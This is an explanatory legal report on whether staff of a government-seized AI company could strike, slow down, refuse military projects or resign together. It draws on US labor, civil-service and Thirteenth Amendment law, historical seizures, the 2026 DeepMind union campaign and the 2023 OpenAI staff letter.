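Congress could revive the offense in a law for seizing AI companies. The word "encourage" could then cover a single message urging colleagues to stay home. A defendant would object that the First Amendment protects urging people to do something that is not itself a crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld an immigration law against a similar objection by reading "encourages or induces" to cover only deliberately soliciting or assisting unlawful acts. A law that punished organizers but not strikers would be harder to uphold this way.

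### Injunctions at seized businesses

The government evidently managed without injunctions in the 36 wartime seizures that Justice Rutledge counted, though it could resort to the draft and section 6.

The coal case showed how quickly an injunction could work. By Vinson's account, only sixteen days passed between the government's lawsuit and the fines.

After 1947 the government repeatedly used injunctions against railroad strikes. When engineers, firemen and switchmen threatened to strike in May 1948, the 1943 Act had expired, so President Truman seized the railroads under the 1916 law that Wilson had used. Judge Goldsborough's injunction against that strike extended the coal ruling considerably, because Vinson had based much of his argument on the 1943 Act. The appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot after the dispute ended, so it never decided whether Goldsborough was right.

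Truman seized the railroads again in August 1950, and the government held them until May 1952. In December 1950 and early 1951, large numbers of yard workers in Chicago and other rail centers stayed off the job, many by calling in sick. The government obtained injunctions, and the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen paid fines for contempt, but many of the men stayed out. In February 1951 the Army, which was operating the railroads, granted an interim raise and told the strikers to return within about two days or lose their jobs. Most went back. In March 1952 a three-day strike on the New York Central and other lines ended after a judge issued a restraining order.

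Injunctions worked better against unions, which had officers to name in the order and money to lose, than against men who acted without instructions from the union. The Army eventually dealt with those men as an employer would, by offering a raise and threatening to fire them.

### The federal strike ban and the 1981 controllers' strike

Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act in June 1947, three months after the coal ruling. Section 305 made it unlawful for anyone "employed by the United States or any agency thereof" to take part in a strike. The agency had to discharge a striker immediately, and the striker could not work for the government again for three years. Section 305 carried no prison term.

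In 1955 Congress replaced it with a criminal law, which is now split between two sections of the U.S. Code. Section 7311 of title 5 bars anyone who takes part in a strike against the government from holding a position in it. Section 1918 of title 18 makes a violation a felony, punishable by a fine and up to a year and a day in prison. Section 7311 also bars anyone who "asserts the right to strike," but in 1969 a federal court held that this part violated the First Amendment. A federal employee may therefore argue that she should have the right to strike, but she still may not take part in a strike.

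The government has enforced the ban much more strictly at some times than at others. In March 1970 about 200,000 postal workers struck illegally. President Nixon sent soldiers to sort mail in New York, but the government fired no one, and Congress soon raised the strikers' pay.

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out after their union had sought a large raise and a 32-hour week. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired the 11,345 who did not. Courts fined the union heavily, prosecutors brought criminal charges against some local leaders, and the Federal Labor Relations Authority withdrew the union's right to represent controllers. The fired controllers were barred from returning to the Federal Aviation Administration until President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993.

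In *Schapansky v. Department of Transportation* (1984), the Federal Circuit held that the agency could infer that a controller had taken part in a strike if he was absent without authorization while the strike was common knowledge. A controller who had stayed home for another reason had to explain why.

The ban was the same in substance in 1970 and 1981, so the law alone doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the government could do without the controllers for a while. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not struck kept many flights running, but nobody could replace 200,000 postal workers at short notice.

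### Whether the ban covers an employee for one purpose

No court seems to have decided whether a worker at a seized company commits this crime by striking. A prosecutor's best argument is that section 7311 covers an "individual" who holds a position in the government and doesn't mention the definition of an employee in section 2105, so the lack of an appointment would not automatically settle the question. Section 305 was broader still, and Congress wrote it soon after the Supreme Court had found that the miners' relationship to the government was that of employees to an employer. The prosecutor could add that a strike at a laboratory the government was running would be a strike against the government in the ordinary sense.

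The worker would answer that she had never accepted or held a position in the government. She worked at the same desk under the same contract as before, and had signed none of the affidavits that new federal employees sign. Vinson had treated the miners as employees only for an injunction case, and courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. She could also point out that when Congress created a crime for seized plants in 1943, it exempted people who merely stopped work, so applying the general ban to her would punish conduct that Congress had chosen to exempt.

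The railroad seizures provide some practical evidence for the worker's side. In 1951, section 305 required agencies to discharge striking federal employees at once. Instead, the Army gave the yard workers a deadline and took back those who met it. This suggests the government did not think section 305 covered them, since otherwise it was ignoring a direct command from Congress. The Army may have acted only because it needed the trains to run, but on balance the worker has the better case.

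The answer would change if she accepted a federal appointment, because she would then clearly hold a position in the government.

### Emergency injunctions without a seizure

The government does not need to seize a company to stop a strike for a time. The Taft-Hartley Act created a procedure for national emergencies that works as follows:

1. The president appoints a board of inquiry, which reports on the facts of the dispute without recommending a settlement.
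2. The president may then direct the attorney general to ask a federal court for an injunction.
3. The court can grant it if the stoppage affects an entire industry or a substantial part of one and would imperil national health or safety, under the section reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 29, §178*.
4. If the two sides have not settled after 60 days, the board reports again, and the workers vote on the employer's last offer.
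5. After about 80 days the attorney general must ask the court to lift the injunction, and the workers may strike.

The Norris-LaGuardia Act does not apply to these cases, as notes published by J. J. Keller Compliance Network confirm. The government therefore does not need to argue that it employs the workers, which was the hardest part of its case in 1946.

President Truman first used the Taft-Hartley Act's national emergency procedure in March 1948, in a dispute at the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which a private contractor ran for the government. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a nationwide steel strike because of the strike's effects on defense projects. President George W. Bush was the last to use the procedure, in 2002, after employers locked out dockworkers at West Coast ports.

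A president might have some difficulty using the Act against a strike at one AI company. He would have to show that the company was a substantial part of its industry, which could be plausible for one of the three or four leading developers, and that a pause in its work would endanger the country. The lack of a union would not be a complete defense, because the Act defines a strike to include any concerted stoppage or slowdown by employees.

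In April 1948, when the mines were back in private hands, Goldsborough fined the mine workers' union $1.4 million and John L. Lewis $20,000 for contempt of an injunction issued under this procedure.

The government cannot always hold a union responsible for its members' conduct. In the 1950 coal strike, the order in *United States v. International Union* required the parties to keep the existing terms of employment unless they agreed otherwise, and to bargain in good faith. The union instructed its members to return to work, but they stayed out. The judge acquitted the union of contempt because the government had not proved that the union was responsible for the continuing strike.

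### Organizing by AI staff in 2026

Most AI researchers have no union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites federal figures showing that 3.7 percent of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to one. The most advanced union campaign among AI researchers is at Google DeepMind in London.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's UK staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The Communication Workers Union sought to end the use of Google AI "by Israel and the US military," according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Two weeks later Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By December about 1,200 employees were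 preparing to vote on a union.

The organizers at DeepMind want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let militaries automate killing. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind argues staff can bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on. Organizers have reportedly also discussed "research strikes," in which staff would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant (JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*).

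Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, resigned instead. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that she was objecting to current military contracts, not acting on speculative fears about AI. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance, but she did not think a strike was close.

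Her argument about leverage is plausible for now, since experienced researchers are scarce. But DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organize before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. Highly skilled workers can also overestimate their leverage, as the controllers did in their 1981 strike when they misjudged how quickly the system would fail without them.

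American campaigns have mostly been about job security. More than 100 Google employees rallied in Mountain View, California, in July 2026, and union leaders delivered a petition for protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)).

In September, about 14,000 security guards, including those at the California offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, authorized a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for staffing agencies such as Allied Universal. If the government seized OpenAI, the guards would still work for a company it had not seized, so the 1947 ruling would be a weak basis for stopping their strike.

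### What labor law protects now

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. On a bitterly cold day in January 1959, seven non-union machinists in Baltimore left work because their shop had no heat, and the company fired them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected the walkout.

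AI researchers who walked out over pay, layoffs or unsafe conditions would have the same protection, unless they were supervisors. The company could hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay, but it could not fire the researchers for striking.

A joint refusal to work on a military project is riskier. If the researchers kept doing their other work, the company could call the refusal a partial strike, which the Act generally does not protect, because employees may not choose which assigned tasks to do while still being paid. The company could also argue that the refusal is not for employees' "mutual aid or protection," as the Act requires, because the harm its product does to people in a war zone has too little to do with its own workers' conditions. The researchers might answer that being made to work on weapons is itself a working condition. They would have a stronger argument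 if they asked for a right to be reassigned than if they asked the company to cancel the contract.

Slowdowns are also generally unprotected. An open letter is safer than a slowdown or a refusal of assigned tasks, at least if it connects its complaint to the staff's own jobs. A letter solely about how the military uses a model might not be protected by the Act, and the First Amendment would not protect it because the employer is private.

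The Norris-LaGuardia Act's limit on injunctions can apply even when the workers' motive is political. In 1980 longshoremen refused to load goods bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Act still applied. Researchers who refused a Pentagon project might lose their jobs, but their company would struggle to get a federal court order against them.

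### What seizure would change

The company might well remain the staff's employer under the National Labor Relations Act after a seizure, so the bigger risk is that the staff lose their protection from injunctions. The table assumes the staff are not supervisors.

| Action | Private company | Seized company, if the government counts as employer for an injunction | Appointed federal employees |
|---|---|---|---|
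| Walkout over pay | Protected, though the company can hire replacements | A judge could prohibit it | A crime and grounds for dismissal |
| Joint refusal of a military project | Dismissal possible, injunction unlikely | A judge could prohibit it | Probably a strike, and grounds for discipline in any case |
| Slowdown | Generally unprotected | A judge could prohibit it, but proof would be difficult | Probably a strike |
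| Open letter | Protected if it concerns the staff's own working conditions | Lawful, unless it urges colleagues to defy a court order | Partly protected by the First Amendment |

If employees of an AI company had no union, the government would probably sue the organizers of the walkout, whereas in 1946 it sued the union and Lewis. The court's order would bind other employees only if they knew about it and acted together with the organizers. The organizers would have no union treasury to pay any fines, and they would have to obey the order while they disputed whether the government employed them.

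A slowdown would be much harder to stop than a strike. Officials can quickly tell from a mine's daily tonnage whether the miners are holding back, but nobody can be sure how long it should take to get a new training method working. An official who suspected researchers of stalling might have to prove that a three-week experiment should have taken two. Messages in which the researchers agreed to go slow would be better evidence than their results.

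An open letter that only criticized a military project would not stop any work, so it would not break an order against strikes. But the 1946 order also prohibited "encouraging" the miners to interfere with the mines. If a judge used the same wording at an AI company, employees who signed a letter urging colleagues to stop working could be in contempt.

The US government might find it harder to stop a strike at DeepMind's London offices than one in California. It could not seize those offices by executive order, and an American judge would have difficulty enforcing an injunction against a British union. However, Britain has its own legal limits on strikes.

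### Federal bargaining rights after the March 2025 order

Researchers appointed to the civil service could not strike, but federal law ordinarily lets civil servants bargain through a union. Most cannot bargain over pay, because statutes set it. They can bargain over matters such as schedules, grievance procedures and how an agency carries out layoffs.

The president can remove even this right from an agency if he determines that intelligence, investigative or national security work is "a primary function" of the agency, and that the bargaining law cannot be applied there in a way consistent with national security. Congress excluded the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Earlier presidents added others, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal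 Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026).

On March 27, 2025, President Trump used this power far more broadly. Executive Order 14251 excluded the State, Justice and Veterans Affairs departments, nearly all of the Defense, Energy and Treasury departments, and the Food and Drug Administration. It affected about two-thirds of the federal workforce, according to a 2025 D.C. Circuit order. The Congressional Research Service noted that the executive order did not explain how the excluded agencies' work met the legal test.

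Six unions representing about 800,000 federal employees argued that Trump had issued the order to punish them for suing and criticizing his administration. A judge in California agreed that they had raised a serious question and blocked the order. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, finding that Trump would have issued the order on security grounds anyway. The judges did not decide whether he had exceeded his power under the statute, because that argument was not before them. Judge Owens added that a ruling this early in the case might offer little guidance on the final outcome.

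Agencies have ended union contracts. The Energy Department cancelled some in early 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On* (2026)). On April 9 Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department's agencies to terminate nearly all the contracts the order covered, according to the unions' complaint in *American Federation of Government Employees Local 1410 v. Department of Defense* (2026). Airport screeners, who had gained bargaining rights in 2011, lost their contract in December 2025 despite an injunction. That termination affected 47,000 people, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on “Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs”* (2025).

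Some courts have ruled for the unions, but with limited practical effect so far. In November 2026, a judge found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had tried to "subvert" her rulings restoring its employees' bargaining rights. She could not modify her injunction, which was already on hold during an appeal (Wagner 2026, *Judge: VA is “subverting” court order in union case*). The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which normally hears such disputes, has suspended work on cases affected by the exclusions.

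For AI researchers, much would depend on which agency appointed them. The Defense and Energy departments are the most likely to run a seized AI company, and the order already covers nearly all of both. If Congress created a new agency, a president could easily argue that national security was one of its primary functions and exclude it from the bargaining law. Its staff could still join a union, but the agency would not have to bargain with it. The strike ban would still apply to them, because section 7311 is separate from the bargaining law.

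In December 2025 the House passed a bipartisan bill to overturn the March 2025 order, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It would cancel the order without repealing the president's power to issue such orders, so a president could still issue a narrower one for a seized AI laboratory.

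## Whether staff of a seized company can quit

A researcher who does not want to work under government control can resign, whoever her legal employer is. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 prohibits slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. It binds the federal government, the states and private employers, so neither a seizure order nor an act of Congress could ordinarily make her stay. The law is much less settled when people resign together, and there are several ways to make leaving expensive.

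### The peonage cases

Most of the law on quitting comes from cases about poor laborers in the South. In 1867, Congress outlawed peonage, which is forced labor to pay off a debt, but some states kept prosecuting workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit.

In December 1907 a Black laborer named Bailey agreed to work for an Alabama company for a year at $12 a month, and took a $15 advance. He left after a little over a month without repaying the advance. Alabama law treated this as evidence that he had meant to cheat the company, and its courts would not let him testify about his intentions. The court fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days of hard labor if he did not pay.

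The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that a worker who breaks a labor contract may owe money for the loss he causes, but that the state cannot force him to do the work, either directly or by threatening him with prison. An AI company could therefore sue a researcher who left in breach of her contract, but she could not go to jail for leaving.

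Florida kept a similar law and used it against an illiterate laborer who had failed to work off a $5 advance. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer and was sentenced to a $100 fine, or sixty days in jail if he could not pay. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), and Justice Robert Jackson's opinion explained why the right to quit matters even to people who never use it. Jackson wrote that a worker's general defense against bad pay, hours or treatment is "the right to change employers." If he cannot leave, his employer has little reason to treat him better, and conditions get worse for everyone who competes with him for work. Jackson concluded that no state could make quitting any part of a crime.

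His reasoning fits a seized company well. The staff might have a new manager they did not choose, and a judge might have forbidden them to strike, so resigning would be their main remaining defense.

The right to quit has exceptions. The government can draft people into the armed forces, and courts have allowed a few other traditional duties, such as compulsory work on public roads. In 1911 the Supreme Court also accepted the old rule that a sailor could not desert his ship, and it mentioned a power to punish people who abandon their posts in "extreme cases," which it did not define. These might include an engineer walking out while she was the only person able to shut down a dangerous AI system, but they clearly would not include a researcher giving notice because she disliked a military contract.

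### Quitting under the 1943 and 1947 laws

Congress kept to this rule when it banned organizing strikes at seized plants. In the GovInfo text, section 6(a) of the War Labor Disputes Act exempted people who merely stopped work and anyone who refused "to accept employment," so a miner did not have to take a job at a seized mine.

Under a similar clause in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the U.S. Code's *§143 Saving Provisions*, nothing in the Act makes it illegal for "an individual employee" to quit, and no court may order one to work without his consent. Leaving in good faith because of abnormally dangerous working conditions also does not count as a strike. AI researchers could not easily rely on this last rule, because the dangers they usually complain about are to the public, not to people in the office.

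The word "individual" limits the clause to workers acting on their own. Congress had put much the same clause in the Railway Labor Act of 1926, and the Supreme Court explained in 1930 that the clause protected each worker's liberty and did not affect proceedings against "combinations or group action." The appeals court in *France Packing Co. v. Dailey* relied on that explanation in 1948 to distinguish quitting from striking.

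### Resigning together

If forty researchers at a seized company resign on the same morning because each no longer wants to work there, each is exercising a clear right to quit. If they resign to get the government to cancel a project and will come back when it does, they are on strike. A judge would have to decide which had happened, and the resignation letters might look the same in both cases.

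The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Auto. Workers v. Wis. Board* (1949). A union at Briggs & Stratton, a Wisconsin manufacturer with about 2,000 workers, had called 27 surprise meetings during working hours in under five months. The company never knew when its workers would leave or return. A state board ordered the union to stop, and the union objected that the order imposed involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits. Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, rejected the argument because the order did not prevent anyone from leaving the company's service or make it a crime to abandon work "individually" or "collectively." In 1976 the Court overruled the decision on whether states could regulate such stoppages, but not on Thirteenth Amendment grounds.

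Teachers' disputes in the 1960s tested the distinction more directly, because public employees could not legally strike and their unions looked for another way to stop work. In September 1967, most of New York City's teachers, who had given their union signed resignation letters, stayed away when the schools opened. In *Board of Education v. Shanker* (1967), a trial judge of the New York Supreme Court accepted that any teacher could resign. But he found that these teachers did not intend to leave and had signed the letters to get a better contract, so they were on strike.

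The clearest test is *Pinellas Cty. C. Teachrs. Ass'n v. Bd. of Public Instr* (1968), in which the Supreme Court of Florida distinguished striking from resigning. In August 1967 teachers in Pinellas County, who had already signed contracts for the year, announced that they would not start work until the school board improved their pay and conditions. The court upheld an injunction against them. It reasoned that a striker refuses to work but still claims the job, while someone who resigns gives up that claim. The teachers could still resign, even in breach of their contracts, but they would then be unable to work in the school system for a year.

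By that test, the statewide walkout by Florida teachers in February 1968 looks like a strike, although 35,000 teachers submitted resignations. They went back to work after three weeks, according to WLRN, a Miami public radio station. Substitutes had kept most schools open, according to the state archive's website, Florida Memory.

New Jersey's highest court took a stricter view. In 1967 the school board in the town of Union Beach decided not to rehire three teachers active in the local union, including its president. In response, 36 of the 47 teachers resigned, effective about two weeks before the end of the school year. They argued that this was not a strike because they were really leaving. The court considered that irrelevant in *Board of Education v. New Jersey Education Ass'n* (1968). It held that one person may resign from public employment, but two or more may not agree to do so in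 order to leave a government agency "unable to function." It reasoned that a private employer can close down, while a public agency has to keep providing its service.

The New Jersey court also upheld an order against the unions' campaign to stop other teachers from taking the vacant jobs. On that reasoning, researchers at other AI companies could face a similar order if they agreed not to take jobs at a seized one. The court did not order anyone back to work, but the school board had accepted 31 of the resignations and had not asked for such an order.

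A more recent case had the opposite outcome. In April 2006, ten nurses from the Philippines resigned from a Long Island nursing home on the same day, using identical letters. They had complained about unpaid overtime, short staffing and broken promises. Some of them cared for children on ventilators. Each finished their shift and gave 8 to 72 hours' notice before the next one. A local prosecutor charged the nurses with conspiracy and endangering their patients, and also charged the lawyer who had advised them.

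In *Matter of Vinluan v Doyle* (2009), the New York Appellate Division stopped the prosecution of nurses who had resigned. Their resignations were part of each alleged crime, so the charges would in practice have punished them for not staying in their jobs. The nurses had planned their resignations together, but that did not change the result.

The judges did not treat this as one of the "extreme cases" because the nurses worked for a private employer, other nurses could do the same work, and the home had found cover. A government lawyer would argue that AI researchers at a seized company are different because they serve the public, few people could replace them, and national security depends on their work. The lawyer would still have to justify giving the most valuable staff less freedom to leave than everyone else.

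None of these state decisions would bind a federal judge in a seizure case. James Gray Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, points out that the Supreme Court has never adopted a standard for labor rights claims under the ban on involuntary servitude. He proposes a standard drawn from *Pollock* that would protect any right workers need to prevent harsh treatment. Researchers could use his test to defend resigning together, since one resignation might not worry an employer. Courts have not accepted the test so far.

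The most likely result is somewhere between those in New Jersey and New York. The 1946 coal order, as Vinson described it, prohibited the union from encouraging interference with the mines "by strike or cessation of work," and a judge could apply similar wording to someone collecting resignation letters as a bargaining tool. It would be far harder to apply it to researchers who had returned their laptops, started other jobs and asked for nothing.

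### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

AI staff have already shown that a threat to resign can be powerful. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days, and almost none of the signers had to leave.

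Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reports that the signers of the employees' letter "may resign" unless the directors step down and reinstate Altman. Their position was close to what the New York judge found in 1967, since they wanted to keep their jobs under different leadership. If the government had been running OpenAI, its lawyers could have called the letter a strike threat and asked for an order against the organizers.

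OpenAI's staff would have had a stronger legal argument than the teachers because they had other jobs to go to. According to the letter quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, Microsoft had promised positions for all of them. Under the Florida test, anyone who took a Microsoft job and gave up all claim to the old one would have resigned. The threat to leave, which worked, was therefore legally weaker than actually leaving would have been.

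OpenAI's staff also had the advantage that Microsoft, the company's largest investor, could hire them with little risk of a lawsuit. A seizure could remove that advantage. A rival that offered jobs to a seized company's entire research staff might be accused of interfering with government operations, and might risk losing any government contracts it had.

### Wartime job controls and the plan to draft strikers

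During the Second World War, the government kept workers in war industries mostly by limiting when other employers could hire them, rather than by forbidding them to quit. Under the rules of the War Manpower Commission, which managed the civilian labor supply, a worker who left an essential job needed a "statement of availability" before another employer could hire him. Without one, he could still quit, but he generally had to wait 60 days without pay before starting a new job.

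The draft was a stronger threat, because men in essential jobs could get a deferment from military service and could lose it if they quit. Late in 1944 the government told draft boards to call up men under 38 who left such jobs without permission. President Roosevelt also asked for a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to jobs. The House passed a version in February 1945, but the Senate rejected the final bill in April.

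On May 25, 1946, during a strike on railroads the government had already seized, President Truman asked Congress for power to draft workers who were on strike against the government. While he was speaking, an aide handed him a note that the strike was over. The House passed his bill that afternoon by 306 votes to 13, but on May 29 the Senate voted 70 to 13 to remove the draft section. The conservative Republican Robert Taft and the liberal Democrat Claude Pepper both opposed that section.

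The plan relied on the exception for military service. A train engineer in uniform could have been ordered to drive his usual train and court-martialed for refusing. Courts never had to decide whether the exception covers this. Compelling people to do their old civilian jobs under military law would go well beyond compelling them to fight.

A president could not draft AI researchers without a new law, because the general power to induct people expired in 1973. The existing registration system would also miss many of them, since it excludes all women, as well as men on temporary visas.

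### Restraints on a researcher who leaves

A researcher who resigned from a seized company would still have duties to it. Her employment contract almost certainly requires her to keep the company's secrets after she leaves. If she had worked with classified information, she would also have signed a lifelong secrecy agreement with the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

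Trade secret law is the main risk for someone who joins a rival. Taking files can be a crime, and in 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing documents about the company's AI computing systems. A company has less control over what a researcher remembers. Under the federal trade secrets law of 2016, a judge cannot bar her from a new job merely because of what she knows, and can limit her work there only on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret.

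California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, which is partly why researchers there change companies so easily. Congress could override California's rule in a takeover law, for example by barring anyone who left the seized company from working on advanced AI elsewhere for a year. Employees could still quit, so a court might not call this involuntary servitude. But it would take away the right to change employers, which Jackson thought protected workers, and for someone who has only ever done AI research it would come close to a ban on working.

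A noncitizen is less free to quit. Someone who leaves a job on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsoring employer, change status or leave the country. jhallard counts visas as one of the tools a determined government could use, by speeding up renewals for companies that cooperate and tightening the rules for others. He also suggests that the government could require clearances for some AI work and exempt only the companies it favored.

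The law limits how far officials can use immigration status to keep staff from quitting. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court defined involuntary servitude as labor compelled by physical or legal force, or the threat of it, and said that threatening an immigrant with deportation might qualify. An official who told a researcher to keep working or lose her visa would be taking a serious legal risk. Coercion would be much harder to prove if no one threatened her and her visa renewal was just very slow.

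Losing unvested stock would not count as servitude under that definition, because it is only financial pressure, even when the stock is worth several million dollars. OpenAI once went further and pressured departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, with their vested shares at risk if they refused. It abandoned the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it. A seizure might make unvested stock less effective at keeping staff, since people have less reason to wait for shares that are losing value.

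The government has the most power over work abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a license to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar rule for training AI models. A researcher could then still quit and join another American company, but would need a license to train models for a company in China.

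### Whether departures would defeat a takeover

jhallard argues that taking over an AI company by force would destroy much of what made it worth taking. The government can replace the chief executive, but it "can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week." In his scenario, the government compels a company to remove the limits built into its model. The staff comply, but they work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as it should.

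Three or four important people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers, who have strong convictions and can afford to go. Their managers spend the next months reorganizing teams. Investors become nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government has to rescue it. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

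He calls this a thought experiment with invented details. Its most convincing claim is that a few people hold knowledge nobody has written down. He cites Meta, which hired rivals' researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not regained a place among the leaders when he wrote in early 2026.

The scenario also assumes that the government seizes one company and leaves the others alone. If it took over all the leading American developers, a researcher who resigned would have far fewer places to go. She could move abroad, join an open-source project or retire, and jhallard expects some people to do that. But many researchers have families, mortgages or visas, and would probably stay.

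The government's goal also matters. If it needs a new world-leading model every few months, it needs willing researchers. If it only wants to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or to keep foreign spies from getting an existing one, it could succeed even if half the staff left.

jhallard's own counterargument is that staff are losing their leverage as AI companies automate research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can fall apart under pressure. One that depends on 15 executives supervising automated research is much easier to control, because governments know how to deal with executives. The government might therefore do best to wait.

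He cites xAI's MacroHard project, an attempt to automate large parts of the software engineering and operational work that still needs human judgment. He also mentions reports that xAI's staff used Claude to develop software until Anthropic cut them off. The trend has continued since he wrote, and as of December 2026 AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

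jhallard thinks automation will probably reach support, operations and finance staff first, and software engineers next. He leaves open whether it can replace the core researchers, and allows that the last 50 people in the building might keep enormous leverage indefinitely. If he is right about that order, staff who mainly write code have already lost more leverage than the few who choose the direction of research.
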